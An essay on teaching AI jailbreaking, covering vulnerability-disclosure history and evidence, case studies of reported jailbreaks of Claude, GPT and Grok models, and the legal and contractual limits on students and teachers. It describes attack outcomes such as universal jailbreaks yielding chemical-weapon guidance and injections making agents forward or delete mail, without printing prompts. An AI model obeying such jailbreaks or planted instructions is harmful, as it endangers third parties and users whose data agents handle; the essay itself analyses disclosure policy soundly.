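In 2019, YouTube's rules prohibited "instructional hacking", which meant videos that show how to get round secure computer systems or steal passwords and personal data. That July, YouTube took down a video by Kody Kinzie, who taught security to beginners on the channel Null Byte, and penalised the channel. The penalty kept Kinzie from uploading a new lesson about launching fireworks over Wi-Fi for Independence Day. After Kinzie and other security teachers complained publicly, YouTube put the video back and said removing it had been a mistake.

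The rule described what a video shows, but whether a lesson is harmful depends mostly on who watches it and whose system they then attack, and a moderator can't see either. A lesson on testing your own Wi-Fi may contain the same steps as one on stealing a neighbour's.

Even accurate moderators would make many mistakes at YouTube's scale, because most hacking lessons are presumably harmless. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 such videos are harmful and moderators judge 95% of each kind correctly. They would remove 95 harmful videos and 495 harmless ones, so about 84% of removals would be wrong. A lighter rule would leave more harmful videos up. Having specialists review the difficult cases could reduce both kinds of error, but that is slow and expensive. Kinzie had enough of an audience to make a fuss, but a teacher with 50 subscribers might have had to rely on the ordinary appeal process.

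Jailbreaking lessons would be at least as hard to sort. A moderator might be able to tell a prompt from a general explanation, but would have to test the prompt to know whether it still works and on which models.

### How well the comparison with AI holds up

The main ethical rule in hacking classes is to attack only what you own or have permission to attack. The rule works well for prompt injection, because someone who plants instructions for a stranger's AI agent is plainly attacking somebody else's system. It works badly for jailbreaking, because a student who jailbreaks a chatbot from their own paid account could keep Alashwali's pledge about accounts and still get help with a crime. The company that runs the model may object, but the victim may have nothing to do with the chatbot. A jailbreaking course therefore also needs rules about what students may ask for.

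Older hacking courses usually demanded more preparation. Aycock taught fourth-year students, and Ford and Allen's students had to know assembly language, which gives instructions to a computer's processor almost directly. These requirements probably kept out many people who wanted a quick way to do damage, and students who were years into a degree had something to lose. McCarthy's jailbreaking course welcomes people who have never used a language model. But the difference is smaller than it sounds, because 20 of Alashwali's 39 students found their attack easier to carry out than they had expected, and the best-defended AI models now take far more skill to jailbreak than ChatGPT did in 2023.

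Jailbreaking is safer to teach than virus writing in one respect. A virus copies itself, so a careless student could have infected thousands of strangers, and much of Calgary's lab was designed to prevent that. A jailbroken chatbot only produces an answer, so an accident in class is unlikely to hurt anyone unless the model can also act on the internet. Almost all the danger comes from what people deliberately do afterwards, and Calgary's clean record provides the least evidence about that.

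Trabelsi's findings are therefore the better guide. They suggest that many people who take a jailbreaking course will soon try the technique on a real product, even if they have promised not to. Most of them will probably ask for something silly. Trabelsi could see the attacks because they crossed a network that the university monitored. AI companies are in an even better position to see attacks on the models they host, though not on open-weight models that people run at home. If a class agreed to take part, OpenAI or Anthropic could count jailbreak attempts from the students' accounts before and after the lessons. The company could also read the requests to find out how many students wanted something silly and how many wanted help with a crime.

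## What the disclosure debate teaches about publishing attacks on AI

Most hacking classes teach attacks that others have already published. People were debating whether to publish attacks at all long before these classes existed, and one of the first debates was about door locks.

At the Great Exhibition in London in 1851, the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs picked a Chubb lock that was reputed to be unpickable. He then took about 51 hours over 16 days to open a lock that the Bramah company had displayed in its shop window for decades with a reward of 200 guineas. Some people objected that discussing such weaknesses openly would help burglars. In an 1853 treatise on locks, the editor, Charles Tomlinson, answered that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than a book could teach them, so silence would mostly keep honest buyers ignorant.

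That was a good answer in Hobbs's case, because a worried customer could buy a better lock. It was less convincing in 2003, when Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to derive the master key for a whole building from one ordinary key. Blaze wrote that the only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a culture clash between Blaze, who came from a field where people publish flaws, and locksmiths who called him irresponsible. Both sides had a point. Building managers could now decide whether a master key was worth the risk, but replacing locks by hand is slow and expensive, and a thief who read the paper could use the method in the meantime.

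### Secrecy, full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

The best case for secrecy is that software contains so many flaws that finding and announcing one barely makes it safer, while attackers get something they can use. Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that disclosure costs more than it is worth for roughly this reason, according to Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*

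Supporters of full disclosure, which means publishing the details of a flaw immediately, don't trust companies to act without pressure. A company can ignore a flaw for years if nobody else knows about it, and its customers can't take precautions. Publication also hurts the company. Arora and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which firms lost market value after flaws in their products became public.

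Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. Its supporters want to keep some pressure on the maker without giving attackers a head start, so the deadline is essential. In a 2004 economic model, Arora, Telang and Xu concluded that neither secrecy nor instant publication is best, and that a coordinator can shorten the delay to make companies produce patches on time. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked in a similar way since 1988. It takes reports, arranges fixes with the affected companies and helps to publish advisories afterwards, and no single company can keep a finding secret indefinitely.

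### What the measurements show

Disclosure seems to make companies fix flaws faster. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found this in 2005 using records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus. In the version of the study they published in 2010, disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

The effect on attacks is more complicated. Arora and colleagues used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, so nearly any traffic reaching them was suspicious. They compared traffic from nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003 with known signatures of attacks on 328 flaws picked at random from a public database. In the first period, 210 of the flaws had a patch, 80 were public but had no patch, and 38 were still secret. By the last period, only five were secret.

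On average, patched flaws attracted more attacks than secret flaws or public ones without a patch. But once the researchers accounted for how much time had passed, patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. Patching one that nobody had announced caused a sudden rise in attacks, which then gradually faded. Attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, and for a while many users haven't installed it. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell rapidly.

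This last result supports the case for publishing, but the study's data are incomplete. All the flaws came from a public database, so every "secret" flaw was one that somebody later announced. Flaws that criminals never reveal would be missing. Honeypots also can't record attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws disclosed immediately and in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets. It also raised the risk of a first attack on any given day after the report. But according to a summary from a Temple University doctoral class, the total volume of attacks didn't change. Attackers struck earlier, and the flaw stopped being useful to them sooner. That tradeoff is reasonable for a company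 that installs patches within days but bad for a small hospital that takes months.

Publishing working attack code may be worse than only describing the flaw. Kenna Security, which sells software for managing security flaws, studied 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. Its *Responsible Exposure?* reports that attackers gained an average advantage of 47 days when somebody released the attack code before a patch existed. According to the company's press release (TMCnet, 2020), releasing attack code early did not create a sense of urgency to fix the problem. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that disclosure speeds up patches, because the two studies measured different things. Telling the public that a flaw exists can embarrass the software's maker into fixing it. Publishing the code as well may add little embarrassment while saving attackers most of their work.

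Arora and colleagues give a simple model of why that saving matters. In slightly simplified notation, an attack is profitable if

k × [v × n × (1 − p) − c] > F

where k is the number of attacks the attacker can launch, v is the value of a success, n is the share of systems with the flaw, p is the share of those that their owners have patched, c is the cost of each attack, and F is the one-off cost of building or obtaining the attack code.

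In an invented example, an attacker can launch 1,000 attacks at 10 cents each, half of all systems have the flaw, nobody has patched it, and each success is worth $2. The attacker would make $900 before the cost of developing the code. If development costs $2,000, the attacker won't bother. If somebody publishes the code, that cost falls to almost nothing and the attack becomes profitable. Once owners have patched 95% of the vulnerable systems, the attacker would lose $50 even with free code.

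A jailbreak that people can copy and paste also brings F close to zero, but p is different. The software in these studies often depended on thousands of owners to install a patch, whereas a company that hosts its own AI model can install a fix for everyone at once. The sudden rise in attacks after a patch should therefore be much smaller for a hosted model, though it could still occur on other companies' models that have the same weakness.

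### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a dispute in 2019 over GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI released in stages because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics borrowed their arguments from the same field. Shevlane and Dafoe objected that those arguments depend on facts about software that may not hold elsewhere.

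They compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. It helps attackers little if they would have discovered the same thing themselves or learned it from each other, or if they can't understand and apply it. It helps defenders a lot if they didn't already know what it reveals, many people can work on a solution, and a good solution exists and is easy to spread.

Ordinary software does well on nearly all of these counts. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. New flaws are also fairly easy to find, so attackers might have found a published flaw anyway. Nuclear engineering is at the other extreme, since publishing a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

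Published knowledge most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use it but not skilled enough to have discovered it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". A finished tool widens this group to include people with almost no skill, while a paper that contains only an insight is most useful to people who are already quite capable.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. But they were thinking mostly of AI that imitates people, such as the synthetic voice that criminals used to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. Recognising people by their voices is a social habit that nobody can patch. Their list of factors still applies to jailbreaks, but their conclusion may not, because a jailbreak exploits a flaw in a product that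 its maker can try to fix.

### How jailbreaks compare with other flaws

The table roughly assesses five kinds of flaw. Jailbreaks have two rows because a company can update a model it hosts but not a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

| Flaw | Can anyone fix it? | Who has to act? | Would attackers find it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software flaw | Usually, often within weeks | The maker, and users who don't get automatic updates | Often |
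| Blaze's master-key flaw | Only by replacing the system | Every building owner | Some would |
| Jailbreak of a hosted model | One technique at a time, at some cost to honest users | The company that runs the model | Often on weak models, less often on the best-defended |
| Jailbreak of a downloaded model | Not in existing copies | Everyone who runs a copy | Usually |
| Prompt injection | Not completely, but developers can limit the damage | Every developer who builds on a model | Usually |

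Fixing a jailbreak involves a bigger trade-off than fixing most software flaws. A normal patch removes a mistake that nobody wanted, but a filter that blocks one more jailbreak will often block some innocent requests too. In their article on disclosure, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, dispute Google's view that such fixes require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They note that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

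A fix for one model usually leaves the others exposed. 0DIN, which pays people for flaws in AI systems, lists one jailbreak, rated low in severity, as affecting 18 models from nine companies. 0DIN (2025) published it eight months after it was reported in March 2025. The list includes GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released about a month after publication, so the jailbreak apparently worked on a new model when anyone could already read about it. 0DIN (2026) waited almost a year to publish another jailbreak, which affected three Claude models. A critic of OpenAI's staged release told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in software disclosure are often only about a month. Jailbreaks may need longer because so many companies have to act, but a longer delay won't help if those companies don't hear about the flaw or don't test new models for it.

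Whether attackers would find a jailbreak anyway depends on the model. Gleave and Barton-Cooper write that testers used simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the two models that failed FAR.AI's test. On models like those, publishing one more probably makes little difference, much as Rescorla argued about software. Blocking one also does little good, because so many others remain. On the two models that resisted, a working universal jailbreak would be rare and valuable, and few attackers could find one alone. But some attackers have help. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks.

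Full disclosure is weakest as a policy for dangerous jailbreaks because the people at risk can't protect themselves. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years targets chips* (2026) reports that in June 2026 researchers at Paradigm Shift published a hardware flaw in some iPhones that Apple can't fix with a software update. An owner who hears about the flaw can at least guard the phone more carefully or buy a new one, but nobody can take a similar precaution against a stranger who persuades a chatbot to explain a chemical weapon. Only the company that runs the chatbot can block the jailbreak, and a private report is enough for it to do so.

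The people who can limit the damage from prompt injection are the thousands of developers who build on models, and no private report could reach them all. Publishing a clear description of a new type of injection therefore helps them defend their products, even if no model maker can fix it. Publishing a finished attack on one named email assistant helps them much less.

### Why private reporting often fails

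Coordinated disclosure only works if the model's maker listens. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now called SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak of its model and included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. One of Google's reporting options is a thumbs-down button on the answer, which offers no way to explain the jailbreak method.

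Gleave and Barton-Cooper found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies pay for jailbreaks that help with chemical or biological weapons, but participants must first be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from disclosing even flaws the company has already fixed, unless it consents to publication. The agreement sets no deadline, so it is closer to secrecy than to coordinated disclosure. The finder may not be free to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

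There are good reasons to keep the prompts and the dangerous answers private. Gleave and Barton-Cooper accept this, but they want researchers to be able to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and to warn governments and other affected companies. They also want an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities took a first step by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. The tool will achieve little unless AI companies choose to take part.

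A researcher who gets no answer from a company might post the jailbreak on X, where the company will almost certainly see it. Advocates of full disclosure have long defended this kind of pressure, and their complaint that companies ignore reports is fair, but it doesn't make the post safe.

### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a report about a possible jailbreak had consequences that software researchers would not have expected. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

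Amazon researchers then tested the new models. Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, read their paper after Anthropic sent it to her privately. She explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 wouldn't review the code but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that test whether a patch works.

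On June 12, Anthropic received a government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. In a statement that day, it said that the government had so far provided only verbal evidence, and that the flaws the technique had found were minor and already known. It argued that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

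The following Monday, dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls, CyberScoop reported. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive, given the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. According to Kahn (2026), Moussouris thought that the technique was easy but that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

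On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. On June 30, it lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned the next day.

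By then Anthropic had tested the finding on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic reports that every model it tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could check it. If the result is right, the technique gave attackers almost nothing new. Critics could reply that every company can excuse a weak safeguard by pointing to its competitors. That objection is weaker here than it would be if American companies ran all the other models, because a US order can't take Kimi away from attackers.

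Moussouris had warned that nobody could fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence, because defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day. She was at least partly right. Fable 5 now raises more false alarms on harmless code and passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she calls this "friendly fire". Anthropic gave no figure for how many harmless requests the new classifier blocks, so it's hard to say how much work it disrupts. Disrupting any work to block something that other models do freely still doesn't seem worthwhile.

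The episode did lead to better ways of reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic opened a programme for anyone to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but it requires no nondisclosure agreement, and it lets researchers warn other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing. Fortune (2026) reports that, besides the severity scale, Anthropic and its partners planned a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suspect that government pressure explains why Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks more openly than those involving chemical and biological weapons, which are at least as dangerous.

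#### GPT-5.6 Sol and Pliny's withheld technique

A few weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. This finding was more serious than the earlier one but had milder consequences, and the model was still released to the public that same week. FAR.AI's July test had found no universal jailbreaks, so one clean result from skilled testers evidently doesn't prove that a model has none.

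The two cases may differ in ways that only the governments and companies know about, but the pattern must look arbitrary to an outside researcher. Hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product because of a narrow finding, yet a launch went ahead despite a universal one. Researchers who can't predict what a report will set off have a reason to keep quiet, and companies that fear a shutdown have a reason to demand secrecy from their testers.

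Pliny, who usually publishes immediately, reportedly announced a universal technique on July 24 but withheld it, citing the political climate. Withholding it was better than posting it for anyone to copy, but other attackers can still learn from the announcement that such a technique exists and is worth looking for. Unless Pliny also told the companies how it works, the safeguards remain as weak as before.

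### What carries over to a course

A teacher who uses a flaw that the product's maker has already fixed is doing what most textbooks do, and students can see both the attack and the repair. Since the flaw may survive in other products, the teacher should ask whether anyone has told their makers, and wait to teach it if nobody has. Teachers should be most careful just after a fix, when news of the technique is spreading and some companies haven't yet fixed their own products.

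A teacher who shows a class a working attack that nobody has fixed is publishing it, even if the students paid. The teacher therefore has the same duties as anyone else who discovers a flaw, which are to report it first, allow reasonable time for a fix and leave out the finished prompt. If the company ignores the report, the teacher can fairly say in public that the flaw exists and the company did nothing. The details of a jailbreak that helps people make weapons should stay private even after the deadline, because publishing them does not help potential victims defend themselves. A lesson on an unfixed type of prompt injection is easier to justify, because developers in the class can act on it.

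The disclosure debate offers much less guidance on teaching people to invent their own attacks. A skill has no maker to notify and no patch to wait for, so a disclosure deadline would be meaningless. Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone is more useful here. A good course moves people into that zone, where they can understand and apply research they couldn't before. Every technique published afterwards is more useful to those students, whether they defend systems or attack them. Whether a course helps defenders or attackers more depends on who enrols and how much defence they learn, and a teacher can influence both.

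Sellers often say that students could learn the same things elsewhere. Shevlane and Dafoe would not accept this argument from a researcher who expects somebody else to publish the same result soon. They would have the researcher ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Ten teachers can each say truthfully that their own course adds almost nothing because the other nine exist, even if together they make jailbreaking much easier to learn. It would probably be good if every teacher explained why models confuse instructions with data, but it would be much worse if they all sold reusable templates for breaking the best-defended models.

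## What laws, contracts and platforms allow

Teaching people to jailbreak AI models is mostly legal in the United States, although prosecutors can charge a teacher who deliberately helps a student commit a crime. AI companies' contracts ban almost any jailbreaking of a live product without permission, and the usual penalty for students is losing their account. A site that hosts lessons faces little legal risk and can remove them almost whenever it wants.

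### The teacher

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists three parts of a typical claim: someone accessed a protected computer, did so without authorisation or exceeded their authorisation, and obtained information from it. A "protected computer" is practically anything connected to the internet. Offenders can face up to 20 years in prison, and victims can also sue.

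A teacher who explains a jailbreak in a video hasn't accessed anyone's computer, and a recent case suggests that this will matter in court. Amazon sued Perplexity over an AI assistant that shopped inside customers' Amazon accounts at their request. A district court sided with Amazon in March 2026, but in August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes the court's view that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) exists "to prevent intentional intrusion onto someone else's computer". If a company whose software does the clicking isn't accessing the site, a teacher who only describes a method should be safer still. But Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out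 that the court was only judging who was likely to win and left other legal claims open.

Prosecutors could also accuse a teacher of aiding and abetting if somebody commits a crime and the teacher helped and specifically intended to help. Selling a general course to strangers falls well short of that standard, but coaching a student through breaking into an ex-partner's email assistant could meet it. A label such as Learn Prompting's "Ethical testing only" is some evidence of good intentions, but it wouldn't count for much against private messages in which the teacher discussed the crime.

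#### When free speech protects a lesson

The First Amendment protects most instruction, including in unpleasant subjects. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so, and almost no online course would meet both conditions.

Detailed instructions given with criminal intent get less First Amendment protection. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual the killer had followed. An appeals court let the case go ahead, partly because the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of argument, that it intended criminals to use the book. A teacher of jailbreaking would be unlikely to concede that, which makes the case a weaker precedent for suing one.

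The output students get from the model may matter more than the jailbreak. A separate federal law makes it a crime to teach people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent federal crime, or knows that a particular student plans one. A video that showed real answers about chemical weapons would come much closer to breaking that law than one that got the model to reveal a harmless password.

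#### Britain and Germany

British law is stricter about supplying tools. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply an "article" intending that someone use it for a computer crime, or believing that someone is likely to. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. An article includes any program or data in electronic form, so a saved prompt or a downloadable lesson could be one.

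The second version of the offence should worry teachers more, because it doesn't require them to want any harm. A teacher who sells a finished prompt that makes a named email assistant forward its owner's messages, to buyers who include anonymous strangers, may well believe that somebody will use it illegally. Explaining why such attacks work is much safer, since the explanation is likely to be used to fix an application. A prompt that gets a chatbot to write rude songs may not be covered. Section 3A applies only if the expected use is itself a computer crime, such as unauthorised access, and it's doubtful that a paying customer who talks a chatbot out of a refusal commits one.

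Germany's section 202c covers people who prepare to spy on or intercept data by making, selling or distributing passwords, access codes or computer programs whose purpose is to commit such a crime. When it came into force in 2007, security professionals feared that it would outlaw their ordinary tools. A lecturer who gave such tools to students was among those who complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. The court rejected the complaints in 2009, but explained that a program's potential for criminal use isn't enough for the law to cover it and that somebody must have developed or altered it for that purpose.

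The German law covers prompts less clearly than the British one does, because a court would have to decide whether a prompt written in ordinary language is a computer program. An automated tool that sends thousands of attacks clearly is one, so handing out software is legally riskier for a German teacher than handing out slides.

#### Copyright law

American copyright law is a less obvious risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and from distributing tools for doing so. An AI company could argue that its safeguards are such measures. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) warns that some violations are crimes if a person commits them wilfully and for private financial gain. People who sell courses would meet the second condition.

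In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting research into bias and other problems in AI models from section 1201, mainly because it thought researchers' difficulties came from companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption couldn't change. This suggests that the Office didn't see section 1201 as the real obstacle, but it didn't rule that jailbreaking is legal. An exemption would also have done little for people who teach jailbreaking, because these exemptions cover people who get round a protection, not those who distribute tools for doing so.

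Free speech is a weaker defence here than in most areas of law. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order barring the hacker magazine *2600* from posting a program for decrypting DVDs or linking to it. No court seems to have applied that reasoning to jailbreak prompts.

#### New laws and lawsuits

Since 2025, lawmakers have mostly put duties on AI companies. Several American states now require the largest developers to write safety frameworks that address cyberattacks. In April 2026, members of the House of Representatives watched a demonstration of jailbroken models. According to AI Law Wiki's *House Jailbroken AI Demo Federal Framework 2026*, Representative Gabe Evans was struck that the models would answer a question about making a nuclear bomb. The federal framework under discussion included safety guardrails, age checks and limits on state laws. The proposals the site lists are aimed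 at companies, not people who teach jailbreaking.

The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, comes closer to banning teaching by extending the offence of possessing a paedophile manual to guides on making child sexual abuse images with AI. Few people would object to that, and it shows that lawmakers can ban teaching one dangerous use without restricting the rest of the subject.

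No one appears to have been prosecuted for teaching a jailbreaking course. The closest case is probably a civil suit that Microsoft made public in January 2025. Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to access its AI service, bypassing the safeguards, and reselling access along with instructions for making harmful images. The stolen credentials make that a much easier case than one against someone who only explained how to jailbreak a model.

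Contracts are a more immediate concern for most teachers. Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit "providing services that encourage others to violate these terms", and a course that has students attack Gemini without Google's permission seems to do that. Google can suspend or delete the teacher's whole account for a serious or repeated breach, so a teacher who answers students through Gmail and recruits them through YouTube could lose access to both.

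### The student who practises on a live product

A student who jailbreaks a chatbot from their own account probably isn't committing a hacking crime under the CFAA. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls it "a stretch" to treat such prompting as hacking, because the user hasn't stolen a password or broken through any restriction in the code. They asked a question, and the model answered it against its maker's wishes.

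Two decisions support this view. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't violate the CFAA just by misusing information they are allowed to reach. A year earlier, in *Sandvig v. Sessions*, the US District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that academics who planned to give job websites false information would not commit a crime by breaking the sites' terms.

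It isn't fully settled whether prompting an AI model can count as computer fraud. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a medical AI platform, sued its competitor Pathway Medical under the CFAA, the DMCA and its contract, alleging that Pathway used stolen credentials and dozens of prompt injections to extract trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports that Pathway allegedly posed as a medical provider in Florida to get in. Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. OpenEvidence sued Doximity that June, and *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* suggests that this second case could test the computer fraud question. But a court could decide either case on the alleged false identities alone, which would do little to clarify the law for students who don't lie about who they are.

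#### Where practice becomes a crime

The law is much stricter when a student attacks somebody else's system. The CFAA also bans intentionally damaging a computer by sending it a command. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) explains that "damage" includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, and that courts have applied the rule to code that deletes a recipient's emails. A hidden instruction that makes an AI agent delete a stranger's inbox would have the same effect, and the student couldn't easily blame the agent.

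The CFAA also punishes someone who intentionally gets into a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage, even if they did not mean to cause it. Ballard Spahr (2026) argues that a prosecutor could apply this to a person who tells a powerful model to exploit software flaws, switches off its safeguards and leaves it with some internet access. No court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. A student who runs an attacking agent at home would therefore be safer cutting its internet connection completely, as Calgary did with its virus lab.

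Being banned can also change a student's legal position. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures' access to Facebook was unauthorised under the CFAA once it continued after a cease-and-desist letter. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes how Amazon's dispute with Perplexity raised the same issue for AI agents. A student who opens a second account after an automated email closing the first has a harder time claiming to have permission, although such an email isn't quite equivalent to a lawyer's letter.

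Some requests are illegal even if the student means well. Longpre and colleagues note that merely asking a model for certain content can be a crime in some countries, especially with image and video generators. The clearest example is material showing child sexual abuse, which OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI, the company behind Grok, all promise to report. Teachers should never use such material to test whether a jailbreak works.

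#### What the contracts prohibit

The companies' rules are far stricter than the criminal law. The table quotes OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's terms and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which all took effect between July and November 2026. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* gives November 12 as the date of Anthropic's policy.

| Company | What its rules prohibit | Who may do it anyway | Possible penalties |
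|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing" | Partners OpenAI approves case by case | Loss of access, with a right to appeal |
| Anthropic | "jailbreaking or prompt injection" meant to get past its guardrails | People with Anthropic's prior authorisation | Warning, slower or limited service, suspension or termination |
| Google | "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting or prompt injection" | Participants in its safety and bug testing programmes | Suspension or deletion of the Google account, with a right to appeal |
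| SpaceXSI | "Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" | Its official red team, or people with its written consent | Suspension or termination |

OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" is the broadest. It covers a student who wants to find and report a flaw as well as one who wants to show off. The company no doubt wants to stop people from excusing misuse as research, but honest testers have to ask permission under a rule that dishonest ones ignore.

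Anthropic's policy allows security research on systems that a student owns or has permission to test. A student may therefore ask Claude to help attack their own practice chatbot, but may not jailbreak Claude itself. The policy also bans using Claude to bypass the guardrails of other services, so a student who has Claude write jailbreaks for ChatGPT may be breaking both Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules.

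A teacher whose practice bot runs on Claude still needs Anthropic's authorisation for students to jailbreak it, because Anthropic applies its policy to people who use products built on Claude. An open-source model like McCarthy's avoids this requirement. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) allows the company to make exceptions on educational and scientific grounds, but a student can't assume that they have one.

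Many students won't know any of this. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) notes that people tend not to read the terms of AI services and probably don't read the updates either. A teacher who sets an exercise on a commercial model should at least tell the class what they could lose.

#### What a ban costs a learner

Losing a chatbot account matters more now that people write code and do much of their paid work with AI. Google can also restrict a user's whole Google account, which for many people includes years of email and photographs. Google says it notifies users when it confirms a violation and that repeated violations may lead to restrictions, so one clumsy experiment probably won't get the whole account restricted.

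Anthropic prohibits banned users from opening another account or using someone else's, and a classmate who lends them one also breaks the policy. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) bar anyone the company has previously removed, and it doesn't owe them a refund unless the law requires one.

These rules give companies a lot of discretion, which they don't necessarily use against everyone. An established security company such as Mindgard, which shared its image jailbreak of Grok with Axios, can publicise a finding and hope for thanks, but a beginner who did the same from a personal account might have the account closed. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that the implied threat of a ban discourages independent safety research. The threat probably discourages beginners most, because they have no reputation or lawyer to protect them.

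Companies could also sue a user for breach of contract. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that websites can enforce their terms this way even where the CFAA doesn't apply. A lawsuit over a trivial jailbreak would cost the company far more than it could recover, so being sued is a more realistic worry for a business that resells access or copies a product.

### The site that hosts the lesson

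In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most civil claims over what their users post. It also lets them take down material they find objectionable, so a site can usually keep or remove a jailbreaking lesson without much legal risk. It doesn't protect them from federal criminal law or intellectual property claims. European and British law requires sites to do more about illegal content.

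A lesson's fate therefore depends mainly on the site's own rules. Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025 under Rule 8, which forbids interfering with the normal use of the site. Reddit's own staff enforce this rule, rather than the volunteers who run each forum. PiunikaWeb reports that the community got no warning. Rule 8 is an odd basis for the ban, since a prompt that jailbreaks ChatGPT doesn't stop anybody from using Reddit. Some users speculated that Reddit was protecting its data deals with companies like OpenAI.

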